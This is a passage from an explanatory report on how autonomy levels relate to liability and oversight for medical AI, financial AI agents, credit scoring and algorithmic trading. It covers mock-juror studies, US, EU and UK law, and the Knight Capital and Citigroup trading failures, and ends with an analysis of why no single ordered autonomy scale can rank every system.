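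Only the developer's share of liability rises with autonomy, though Xu describes liability in general as rising. The doctor is a primary payer only at Tier 2. She would be most exposed to liability in the middle of the scale, where she has formal authority over a decision but often too little time to use it.

Utah may test a similar idea. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law, published on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 session, with three classes of clinical AI. An assistive system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's decision. A directive system may act first and have the provider check afterwards, as long as it follows an approved protocol. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a provider evaluates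 the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches her. The company behind an integrated autonomous system would be liable as a health provider, with no protection from malpractice claims. The draft has no bill number yet, and the state is still asking for comments.

### When a radiologist disagrees with the software

Few cases about medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have tested how jurors might react. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 adults. Participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and another who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, then decided whether each was liable. The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI. The results for the brain bleed combine Brown's figures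 with more exact ones from AZmed, a company that sells radiology software:

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its normal results are wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI found it, but half its alarms are false | 48.8% |

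In the chest case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality and 63.5% when it had missed it too.

A juror has some reason to count the AI's finding against the radiologist, since it shows that the bleed was detectable. But when the radiologist looks at the scan, she doesn't know whether the alarm is true or false. If half of all alarms are false, rejecting one is an ordinary part of her job. Participants seem to have understood this once they knew the error rate. Hospitals that buy such software therefore have a legal reason, as well as a medical one, to find out how often it is wrong about their own patients.

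The order in which a radiologist reads a scan and sees the AI's result also affects how mock jurors judge her. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up experiment, published in March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors considered the same kind of case. The AI flagged the scan, and the radiologist wrongly found no bleed. Nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when she read it once before the flag and again afterwards. An earlier experiment with veterinary radiologists found that recording an opinion first makes it more independent of the AI. Doing so may also protect a doctor in court, though a second reading takes time.

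Tacconelli's team looked at treatment instead of diagnosis. In their story, a doctor treats a woman with ovarian cancer after consulting the hospital's AI system. The AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient always comes to harm. The 1,202 American participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7:

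| AI's advice | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Non-standard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

In a study of 248 German doctors, participants rated doctors highest for accepting standard advice (6.03) and lowest for rejecting it (5.31). When the advice was non-standard, accepting or rejecting it made no significant difference to the ratings. These ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of lay juries.

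These ratings only partly fit an earlier prediction by legal scholars, which Saenz and colleagues discuss. The scholars identified eight combinations of advice, response and outcome, and expected doctors to face liability in just two, both involving harm to the patient: when they reject correct standard advice, and when they follow wrong non-standard advice. The experiments support the first prediction much better than the second. Saenz and colleagues conclude that trusting a rigorously validated system should reduce a doctor's risk. One of them, Michael Abràmoff, founded the company that makes IDx-DR, but the newer results are consistent with their conclusion.

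This creates a problem for any rule that makes doctors pay for harm involving assistive software. The rule assumes that a doctor uses her own judgement, yet she may pay more if she disagrees with the software. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. The experiments can't show how large this effect is in practice, because participants read a short written case without lawyers or jury discussion, and most real malpractice claims settle before trial.

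### What makers have agreed to pay for

IDx-DR is the clearest case of a maker accepting liability. According to Hanhart and colleagues, its maker, Digital Diagnostics, takes contractual responsibility for diagnostic errors, whereas most AI companies disclaim it. The same researchers call doctors "liability sinks" when they have to answer for AI decisions they have little control over. Digital Diagnostics' *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations* welcomed the American Medical Association's view that makers of autonomous systems should manage liability.

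Hanhart and colleagues don't say whether the promise has a financial limit or what it excludes. Saenz and colleagues note that developers may negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital, or an agreement that the hospital will cover harm caused by its own staff. A clinic that screened someone outside the approved group, or failed to refer a patient with unreadable photographs, might have no protection. The contract is between the maker and the clinic, so it doesn't by itself give the patient a right to payment.

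It also matters whether "diagnostic error" means every wrong result or only those caused by a defect. At its published accuracy, IDx-DR would miss 13 diseased patients in the earlier example of 1,000 people screened. Suppose one in 100 of the missed patients lost enough sight to receive $500,000. The expected cost would be 13 ÷ 100 × $500,000 = $65,000 per 1,000 people screened, or $65 per person, while the national payment for the test in 2023 was $40.28. The share and the award are invented, but the example shows why a company might be willing to pay for defects but unable to pay for every miss.

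Companies that prescribe with AI have turned to insurance. Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah, told Fortune (2026) that it has a malpractice policy covering the AI itself. The policy makes it more likely that money will be available if the company loses a case, but it doesn't settle whether a court would hold the company to a doctor's standard of care. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

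The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla, the acne company, from using its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Patients who suffer physical harm also keep any legal remedy that the agreement doesn't waive. This is useful protection against small print, but it creates no new claim, so a patient who got the wrong cream would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

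For now, US doctors are responsible for their own malpractice whether or not they used AI, and no general federal law divides responsibility between them and the software, as AJMC (2026) reports. In *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, the American Medical Association expects courts to settle most of these questions. It also describes an exception, a federal rule that requires doctors to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discrimination by clinical algorithms. The association opposed creating this liability.

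### Laws that don't use the levels

In the United States, a device's route to market can affect a patient's claim more than the device's autonomy does. Since 1976, federal law has barred states from imposing safety requirements for medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this blocks, or pre-empts, most state-law claims about the design or labelling of a device with premarket approval. A patient can still sue if the maker broke FDA requirements and state law provides a matching claim. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker with 510(k) clearance, largely because that route tests whether a device is similar to an older one, not whether it is safe. Neither case involved the De Novo route.

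The result can be the reverse of what the proposals recommend. Sedasys had premarket approval, so its maker would have had strong protection from lawsuits even though a trained person had to watch the patient throughout. IDx-DR went through De Novo review, so its maker can't count on the same protection, even though no doctor checks its results. Pre-emption doesn't protect doctors or hospitals, so an injured patient who can't sue the maker has more reason to sue them.

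Xu's Tier 3 would require the most autonomous systems to meet a standard equivalent to premarket approval and would make their developers strictly liable. If these systems went through actual premarket approval, federal law would block many of the strict-liability claims. Congress would have to change the law for both parts to work together.

The European Union has gone further in making software companies liable. Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software, including AI, as a product under strict liability. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume the product is defective if the company refuses. It can also presume this if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The maker owes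 the patient just as much if a third party, such as a doctor, also made a mistake.

Under that last rule, having a doctor in the loop protects makers much less than it does under the learned intermediary doctrine. The directive has no autonomy levels. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts will probably expect more from a program sold to sign reports alone than from one sold as a second opinion. A patient's claim against the maker still requires a defect, and claims against doctors remain a matter of national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but listed it for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, according to Xu.

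Even for driving, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't assign responsibility by SAE level. The government authorises particular features of a vehicle for particular places and circumstances. A feature qualifies only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene. A company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. While the feature is on, the person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives, but she must take over when the car issues a valid request to do so, and she remains responsible for things like insurance. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

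A medical version could authorise a program to sign normal chest X-rays for adult outpatients, name the company liable for those reports, and protect the radiologist from claims about scans she was never supposed to see. Tying liability to a specific use suits software that hospitals use in several ways. It would also give patients one clear payer, as Xu wants, without anyone first having to agree on a scale. The handover would be the hard part, because a car can alert its driver to take over, but a radiologist doesn't know about a tumour on a scan that the program has already closed.

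### One missed tumour at three levels

Suppose a program rates a chest X-ray as normal, missing a small lung tumour that a careful radiologist would have seen. The delayed diagnosis causes $1 million in harm. The program has 510(k) clearance, so pre-emption is unlikely to block a claim.

At Bitterman's Level 2, a radiologist reads the scan alongside the program's result, agrees with the result and signs the report. At Level 3, the program signs normal reports by itself, and a radiologist stands by for scans it can't handle. At Level 4, it signs them with no radiologist as backup.

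| Proposal or law | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterman, Aerts and Mak | Radiologist | Developer, because the program never called the radiologist | Developer |
| American Medical Association | Whoever could best have prevented the miss, probably the radiologist | Developer | Developer |
| Xu | Radiologist, unless her review wasn't meaningful | Developer first | Developer first |
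| Present US law | Radiologist, and often her employer | Hospital or developer, if the patient proves negligence or a defect | Hospital or developer, if the patient proves negligence or a defect |

Under Xu's proposal, the developer of a Level 2 system would normally pay nothing for a missed tumour, because the deception test covers errors such as invented citations but not missed tumours. If the radiologist had been accepting nearly all the program's results without checking them properly, the system could move to Tier 3, and the developer would pay first. Under present law, the same carelessness would strengthen the claim against the radiologist.

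The proposals agree much more about Levels 3 and 4, but present law doesn't guarantee that the patient will be paid at those levels. Suppose the developer tested the program properly and told the hospital that it misses one abnormal X-ray in 100. This tumour might be one of the expected misses. The hospital could argue that it chose a well-tested program, and the developer could argue that the program worked as specified. At Level 2, the patient could sue a radiologist who should have seen the tumour, but at Level 4 she may be unable to prove that anyone was at fault, so she could end up paying for the mistake herself.

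## Advice, credit and trading

Unsupervised diagnostic software can harm a patient without anyone having to compensate them. A financial firm's customers usually know whom to hold responsible, because a regulator authorises the firm and expects it to answer for its service, whatever mix of people and software it uses. Autonomy levels therefore matter less for assigning blame in finance, but several people have proposed them, mainly for AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal.

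### Levels for financial agents

The most prominent scale appears in *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The review covers consumer services such as savings, loans and insurance, and defines each level by what the human does.

| Level | Human's role | What the AI does | Example |
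|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request | Summarises a product's terms |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the human | Compares savings products as the user refines the search |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads, with guidance from the human | Builds a plan for switching provider and asks for preferences |
| L4 | Approver | Acts, but the human signs off key steps | Prepares a transfer for approval |
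| L5 | Observer | Acts continuously within limits set in advance | Executes approved actions and logs them for review |

The levels come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025), which treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability. A very capable agent can run at L1 if its designers leave every decision to the user.

Mills gives the observer more authority than Feng's group did. Berchem explains in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that an observer in the original scheme can watch the agent but can intervene only by switching it off. Mills's observer has also set the agent's limits beforehand. The role names are easy to misread. Mills writes that the FCA itself should move towards "AI as Approver", although the approver in the scale is the human.

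*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of security risks, proposes four levels of autonomy for agents that trade or make payments. At Level 0, the agent only advises. At Level 1, it carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people decide on exceptions. At Level 2, it makes a broad range of transactions under a general policy, and people review them periodically. At Level 3, people set only goals and constraints, and nobody oversees individual transactions.

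This scale is the better guide to authority because each level shows how much someone has permitted the agent to do. But it covers only agents built on large language models. Mao and colleagues exclude "programmatic traders", which follow fixed rules and make up most of the software that already trades without anyone approving each order.

In *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Finance*, the investment firm Core VC draws an analogy with self-driving cars and expects technology to automate all financial tasks. That would include deciding whether to borrow and what to save for. J3016 does not grade strategic decisions of this kind.

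None of these scales has become a rule or an industry standard. Mills leaves decisions on the review's recommendations to the FCA's board and executives.

### What UK firms let software decide

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 firms on their use of AI for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Some decision-making was automated in 55% of uses. About 13% of all uses (24% of those with automated decisions) were semi-autonomous, meaning that the software made a range of decisions alone but was designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Another 2% were fully autonomous, and 40% automated decisions in some other way.

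The surveyed firms also rated 62% of uses as low in importance to the firm and 16% as high. The survey reports importance and automation separately, so a reader can't tell whether the 2% of uses that are fully autonomous are minor ones, such as sorting emails, or important ones, such as pricing insurance.

The next survey appeared in October 2026. By then 86% of firms had adopted AI, up from 75% two years earlier, according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report citing the Financial Times, about 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire.

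The 2% is a share of AI uses in the 2024 survey and of firms in the 2026 survey, so the matching figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide on trades by itself. But banks have long used algorithms to carry out trades that somebody else has chosen, so the low figure doesn't mean that people place most trades by hand.

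Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A firm can therefore be fully responsible for a program it can hardly check.

### One mandate, many trades

A robo-adviser uses software to choose and manage a client's investments. A new client answers questions about her goals, her income, when she will need the money and how she would react to a loss. The software converts her answers into a risk score and matches it to a portfolio, perhaps 60% shares and 40% bonds. She then signs a mandate, which authorises the firm to trade for her.

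After that, the software rebalances the portfolio, which means trading to restore the original proportions. Suppose she invests £10,000 and the software acts when either asset's proportion drifts by more than five percentage points. If her shares gain 30% and her bonds stay flat, she has £7,800 in shares and £4,000 in bonds, so shares make up 66% of the total. The software sells £720 of shares and buys bonds with the money, without asking her.

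She has made one large decision, and the software makes many small ones that carry it out. A more cautious service could calculate the same £720 trade, send her a message and wait for her approval. On Mills's scale, the cautious service is at L4 and the automatic one at L5. If she ignores the message, her portfolio stays out of balance, whereas the automatic service would make the trade without her approval.

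A trade can follow the mandate and still be wrong for the client. If she has lost her job since answering the questionnaire, she may need her savings next month, which would make 60% in shares far too risky. The software can't react to a change it has no record of. The fallback is a new questionnaire, so either somebody has to send one or she has to realise that her old answers matter.

The firm's legal duty stays the same however much of this it automates. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/565 requires an investment firm to assess whether its advice or portfolio management suits the client, and using an automated system doesn't reduce that responsibility. In the United States, a registered investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to act in its clients' best interest, whether a person or a program picks the investments. In Britain, Mills writes, firms that use AI to give advice or arrange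 transactions face the same tests as firms that use other methods.

There are good reasons not to let the duty shrink. A client who has handed over every trade depends on the firm more than one who approves each trade herself. A software fault can also affect more clients than one adviser's bad judgement. If the scoring rules treated a one-year goal as a ten-year goal, every client who reported a one-year goal would get the wrong portfolio.

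Automation changes how easily a firm can show that it has done its duty. The two most important British regimes are the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of the business, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said that the regulator would use both to hold bosses responsible for AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *Report issued by the Mills Review*, neither regime is expected to change, but the FCA is expected to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

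Berchem summarises where Mills expects each regime to come under strain. At L4, managers would struggle to oversee AI-run processes effectively, and firms would struggle to show that a customer consented, understood and got fair value. By L5, any evidence of human control would be hard to produce. An executive would have the same responsibility at L5 as at L1, but much less evidence to show a regulator after something went wrong.

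The duty depends on whether the firm is carrying on a regulated activity. Mills's consumer research found that around 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few realise that the formal routes to compensation won't apply. A chatbot that only answers questions is far less autonomous than a robo-adviser that trades, but its user may have less protection because the chatbot's maker may never have needed FCA authorisation.

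### From score to refusal

A lender often starts assessing a loan application with a credit score, an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay. A credit agency may calculate the score from the applicant's past debts and payments, and the lender may add its own data. The lender then compares the result with a cut-off.

The cut-off comes from simple arithmetic. If *p* is the probability that an applicant defaults, a loan is worth making when

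(1 − *p*) × profit if she repays > *p* × loss if she defaults

or, rearranged, when *p* is below profit ÷ (profit + loss). Suppose a loan earns £400 if the borrower repays and costs the lender £3,600 on average if she doesn't. The break-even probability is 400 ÷ 4,000, or 10%. Because the estimate is uncertain, the lender might accept applicants below 8%, refuse those above 12% and refer the rest to an underwriter, an employee who can look at payslips or ask questions.

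Out of 1,000 applications, this might produce 700 automatic acceptances, 200 automatic refusals and 100 referrals. If the underwriter refuses half of the referrals, the lender turns down 250 people, of whom the underwriter has considered only 50. The lender's managers made a decision that affected all 1,000 applicants when they chose the cut-offs, but they did so before any of them applied and knew nothing about them individually.

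The lender finds out about only one kind of mistake. If it accepts somebody who defaults, it loses money and can adjust the score, but it doesn't find out when it refuses somebody who would have repaid. Similarly, the retinal screener's maker doesn't hear about patients the software wrongly sends home. The refused applicant is best placed to suspect an error, but she doesn't know how the lender calculated her risk.

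### When the score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

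The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed an apparent loophole in the word "solely", which a lender could have used by having an employee confirm each refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with credit scores. It began when a lender refused a man credit because of his score, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. He asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and the lender made the decision.

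The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if lenders give it "a determining role" in granting credit, as the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains. Under the operative wording, which Michalsons reproduces, the test is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court reasoned that the applicant could otherwise be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA could refuse to give one on the grounds that it had made no decision, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges returned the case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to determine whether German law contained a valid exception.

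Of the five questions, the SCHUFA ruling mostly affects the question of who chooses. The agency formally proposes and the bank formally chooses, but the court looked at how much the bank's choice depended on the proposal. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* points out that scoring seems to fall outside the prohibition if the lender doesn't give the score much weight, so agencies will probably ask lenders for an assurance of this. An assurance is weak evidence by itself, because a bank may believe its underwriters exercise judgement even if they depart from the score in only one case in a hundred.

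In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

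Britain has since moved away from a general prohibition. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets firms make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the person, let her object and give her access to a human. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful" human involvement, so a decision should still count as automated if an employee merely clicks "refuse" without thinking.

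American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but not to involve a person in the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough. If the lender used a credit agency's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency, disclose any score it used and list the key factors that lowered the score.

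Suppose a lender refuses the same applicant in each of these ways:

| Law | Nobody looked at the application | An underwriter followed the score | An underwriter weighed her payslips as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | Restricted | Restricted, because the score is the decision | Probably not restricted |
| UK Act of 2025 | Allowed, with safeguards | Depends on whether the underwriter's part was meaningful | No special safeguards |
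| US Regulation B | Reasons required | Reasons required | Reasons required |

The European and British rules make an applicant's protection depend on the human's part in the decision, which leads to disputes over how much the underwriter did. The American rule avoids those disputes. Under it, an applicant refused by a model learns the reason, such as "too many recent applications", but has no one who could reconsider the decision.

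The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except for systems that detect financial fraud. The duties for such stand-alone systems now start in December 2027. A lender will have to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to carry it out. An applicant will also be able to ask what part the system played in an adverse decision, even if a human made it. The classification doesn't depend on the size of the loan, so it covers software that assesses a person for a £200 overdraft as well as for a mortgage.

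### Trading at machine speed

MiFID II, the EU's main securities law, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines some details of an order, with limited or no human intervention. These details include whether and when to place the order, its price or quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup reproduces the definition. It has no levels, so a program that only spreads a trader's order over the day is in the same class as one that picks the shares.

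The law requires limits on these programs rather than grading them. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, EU firms must have pre-trade controls that block orders with unusual prices or excessive size, and a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. Real-time alerts must arrive within five seconds of a problem. Since 2011, Rule 15c3-5 has required US brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders above pre-set credit or capital limits.

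Knight Capital, a large American broker, was subject to that rule when its automated order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, failed on 1 August 2012. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an old on-off setting, and on the eighth server that setting started the old program.

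The old program had counted completed purchases and stopped when it had bought enough. Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the program, so the program kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. It produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

That is an average of almost 1,500 trades a second. An alert that met today's European five-second limit would have arrived after roughly 7,400 trades. The several seconds a driver gets to take the wheel of a Level 3 car may be enough on a motorway, but here they were only enough to learn that there was a problem.

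Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old program, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read such messages. When trading began, senior employees saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen lagged under the heavy volume, didn't display the limits and couldn't stop an order. The company had no written plan for disconnecting a faulty system, so engineers tried to repair it while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started the old program on those servers too.

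The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion that it didn't own. At that average pace, the position would have passed $2 million in under a second, so a working limit could have stopped the program before anybody knew it was running.

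Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup in London made an input error, and the software carried out the instruction as entered. On 2 May 2022 the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value, which created orders for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. Because a data feed had failed, the field that the trader used as a check multiplied the quantity by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

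A pop-up then listed 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override most of them with one click. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What reduced the order | Amount stopped | Amount remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that the trader couldn't override | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
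| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $25 billion |
| The algorithm's slow schedule, then the trader's cancellation | Nearly all the rest | $1.4 billion sold |

The trader noticed a strange figure on a risk screen at 09:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, and cancelled the order at 09:10 after several attempts. One index of European shares had fallen just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a separate fine of £33.9 million.

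The monitoring staff were no faster. The usual team was on leave and had passed its work to another desk, which phoned colleagues and searched the news to learn why the market was falling. A separate control team emailed that desk at 09:31, after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

The human cancellation still stopped the algorithm from continuing to sell through the day. It helped only because the algorithm was designed to trade slowly. Even so, at its average pace of about $1.7 million a second, the algorithm sold more than the intended $58 million in roughly 35 seconds.

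The people who set trading limits, or failed to set them, long before the order had more influence on the outcome than anyone at a screen that morning. Citigroup's New York desk had used a firm limit on the total value of such a basket since 2013, but the bank didn't introduce one in London until eleven days after the accident. The FCA found that such a limit would have cancelled the entire order. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, staff had also raised the threshold for suspending trading in a share from a 5% price movement to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the accident.

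A kill switch can't undo completed trades. Knight's loss came from shares that it still had to sell or buy back after the orders stopped. Stopping can also leave a firm exposed if the algorithm was halfway through offsetting a risk, as Citigroup's trader had been trying to do. Cancelling orders is safer than letting them run, but someone still has to manage the positions the firm is left with.

Limits inside one firm also don't control the combined effect of many firms' trades. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. The risk arises when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Even if each firm's agent sold only a modest amount, well within its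 limit, the market could fall sharply.

### The firm, the customer and the person affected

The answers to the five questions differ between a robo-adviser with a mandate, a lender that refers borderline cases and a bank that uses an algorithm to execute a trader's order.

| Question | Robo-adviser | Lender | Trading firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | Software | Credit agency's score, or the lender's own | Trader, often after a customer's request |
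| Who chooses? | Client for the mandate, software for each trade | Managers' cut-off, or the underwriter for referrals | Trader for the order, algorithm for its timing and size |
| Who carries it out? | Software | Lender | Algorithm |
| Who watches? | Firm, and the client through her statements | Lender for defaults, nobody for wrong refusals | Automatic controls and a monitoring desk |
| Who takes over on failure? | Firm, or the client by closing her account | An employee, if the applicant asks | Automatic limits, then staff |

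J3016 divides the driving task between a user and a system. A robo-adviser's client looks a little like a passenger, since she chooses the goal and can leave. The comparison doesn't fit a credit applicant. The lender uses the software and is the credit agency's customer, but a wrong refusal hurts the applicant. She may never have dealt with the agency or agreed to rely on its score, and she can't switch the system off or take over the decision.

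Trading can affect people beyond the firm and its customers. Knight's customers had placed 212 ordinary orders, and Knight bore the direct loss. But in 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%. During those 45 minutes, some outside traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. Pedestrians are in a similar position, and the driving levels don't include them either.

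"Human as observer" on Mills's scale could therefore describe a client who reviews her portfolio or a bank employee who monitors refusals. Clients and bank employees will increasingly have these roles in the same transaction. Suppose a woman approves a loan application that her AI agent prepared (L4), and the bank's agent refuses it within limits that an employee monitors (L5). She can withdraw the application but can't reverse the refusal. The employee could reverse it, but has no reason to look at her case unless she complains.

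## What one ordered scale can and cannot show

The division of work between people and machines is different for each of these systems: a robo-adviser, a lender's scoring system, a trading algorithm, a retinal screener and an insulin pump. Simple counting shows how far any single scale could rank them.

### Thirty-two ways to divide the work

Suppose each of the five questions has a yes-or-no answer: whether the machine proposes the action, chooses it, carries it out, watches for errors, and takes over on failure. A "no" means that a person does the job or that nobody does. The five answers give 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles.

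Under a cautious rule, one system is more automated than another only if its machine does every job the other's machine does, and at least one more. By this rule, a program that proposes and chooses a drug is more automated than one that only proposes it. Few people would object to that ranking, because the person does one job fewer and takes on no new ones. But the rule can't rank a program that only proposes an action against a robot that only carries one out, because each does a job the other doesn't.

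The longest possible scale has six levels. It starts with a machine that does none of the five jobs and adds one job at a time until the machine does all of them. The jobs can be added in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and the scale's designer chooses one. Whichever order the designer chooses, 26 of the 32 possible profiles have no level of their own.

As many as ten profiles can be impossible to rank against each other. One profile outranks another only if it covers all the same jobs and at least one more. There are ten ways to pick two jobs out of five, and none of these ten profiles can outrank another because they all cover the same number of jobs. The 32 profiles form 496 pairs. The rule ranks 211 of them and leaves 285, or 57%, unranked.

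The driving levels avoid this problem. At Level 0, the machine does none of the jobs. At Levels 1 and 2, it carries out some of the driving, and at Level 3 it also proposes, chooses and watches. At Level 4, it also takes over on failure. At Level 5, it does the same five jobs as at Level 4, but without limits on the operating domain. The six levels therefore use four profiles, and each profile after the first keeps the machine's earlier jobs and adds at least one more.

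SAE kept its levels in a single order partly by grading only sustained driving. Automatic emergency braking monitors the road and takes over when the driver fails to react, but it does none of the ordinary driving. Cruise control does part of the ordinary driving and leaves the driver to monitor the road and take over. Neither system is more automated than the other under the cautious rule.

### A retinal screener against a bone-milling robot

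IDx-DR determines whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy, and people act on the result. TSolution One's software plans how to shape a bone, the surgeon approves the plan, and the robot cuts while she watches.

| Does the machine... | Retinal screener | Bone-milling robot |
|---|---|---|
| propose? | Yes | Yes |
| choose? | Yes | No |
| carry out? | No | Yes |
| watch? | No | No |
| take over? | No | No |

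The screener chooses and the robot doesn't, while the robot carries out and the screener doesn't. Neither is more automated by the cautious rule.

A scale could break the tie by giving points for each job. Both machines earn the points for proposing, so the screener ranks higher only if choosing earns more points than carrying out. How many points each job deserves is a value judgement. A health official worried about missed disease might give more points for reaching a diagnosis that no doctor checks. A surgeon worried about injury might give more for cutting living bone. Giving both jobs equal points is also a judgement, because it treats them as equally important.

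The same judgement lies behind the conflicting Level 3 and Level 4 ratings of bone-milling robots.

Some of the answers in the table are debatable, but changing them doesn't always make it possible to rank two systems. Lee and colleagues would say that a Level 3 robot also monitors the operation. The robot would then do three jobs to the screener's two, but only the screener would choose, so neither would rank above the other.

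If the scale rates the referral rather than the diagnosis, the robot ranks above the screener, because the screener only proposes a referral after a positive result and a clinician still has to make it. But someone has to judge that the referral matters more than the diagnosis, and after a negative result there is no referral to rate.

### What yes-or-no answers leave out

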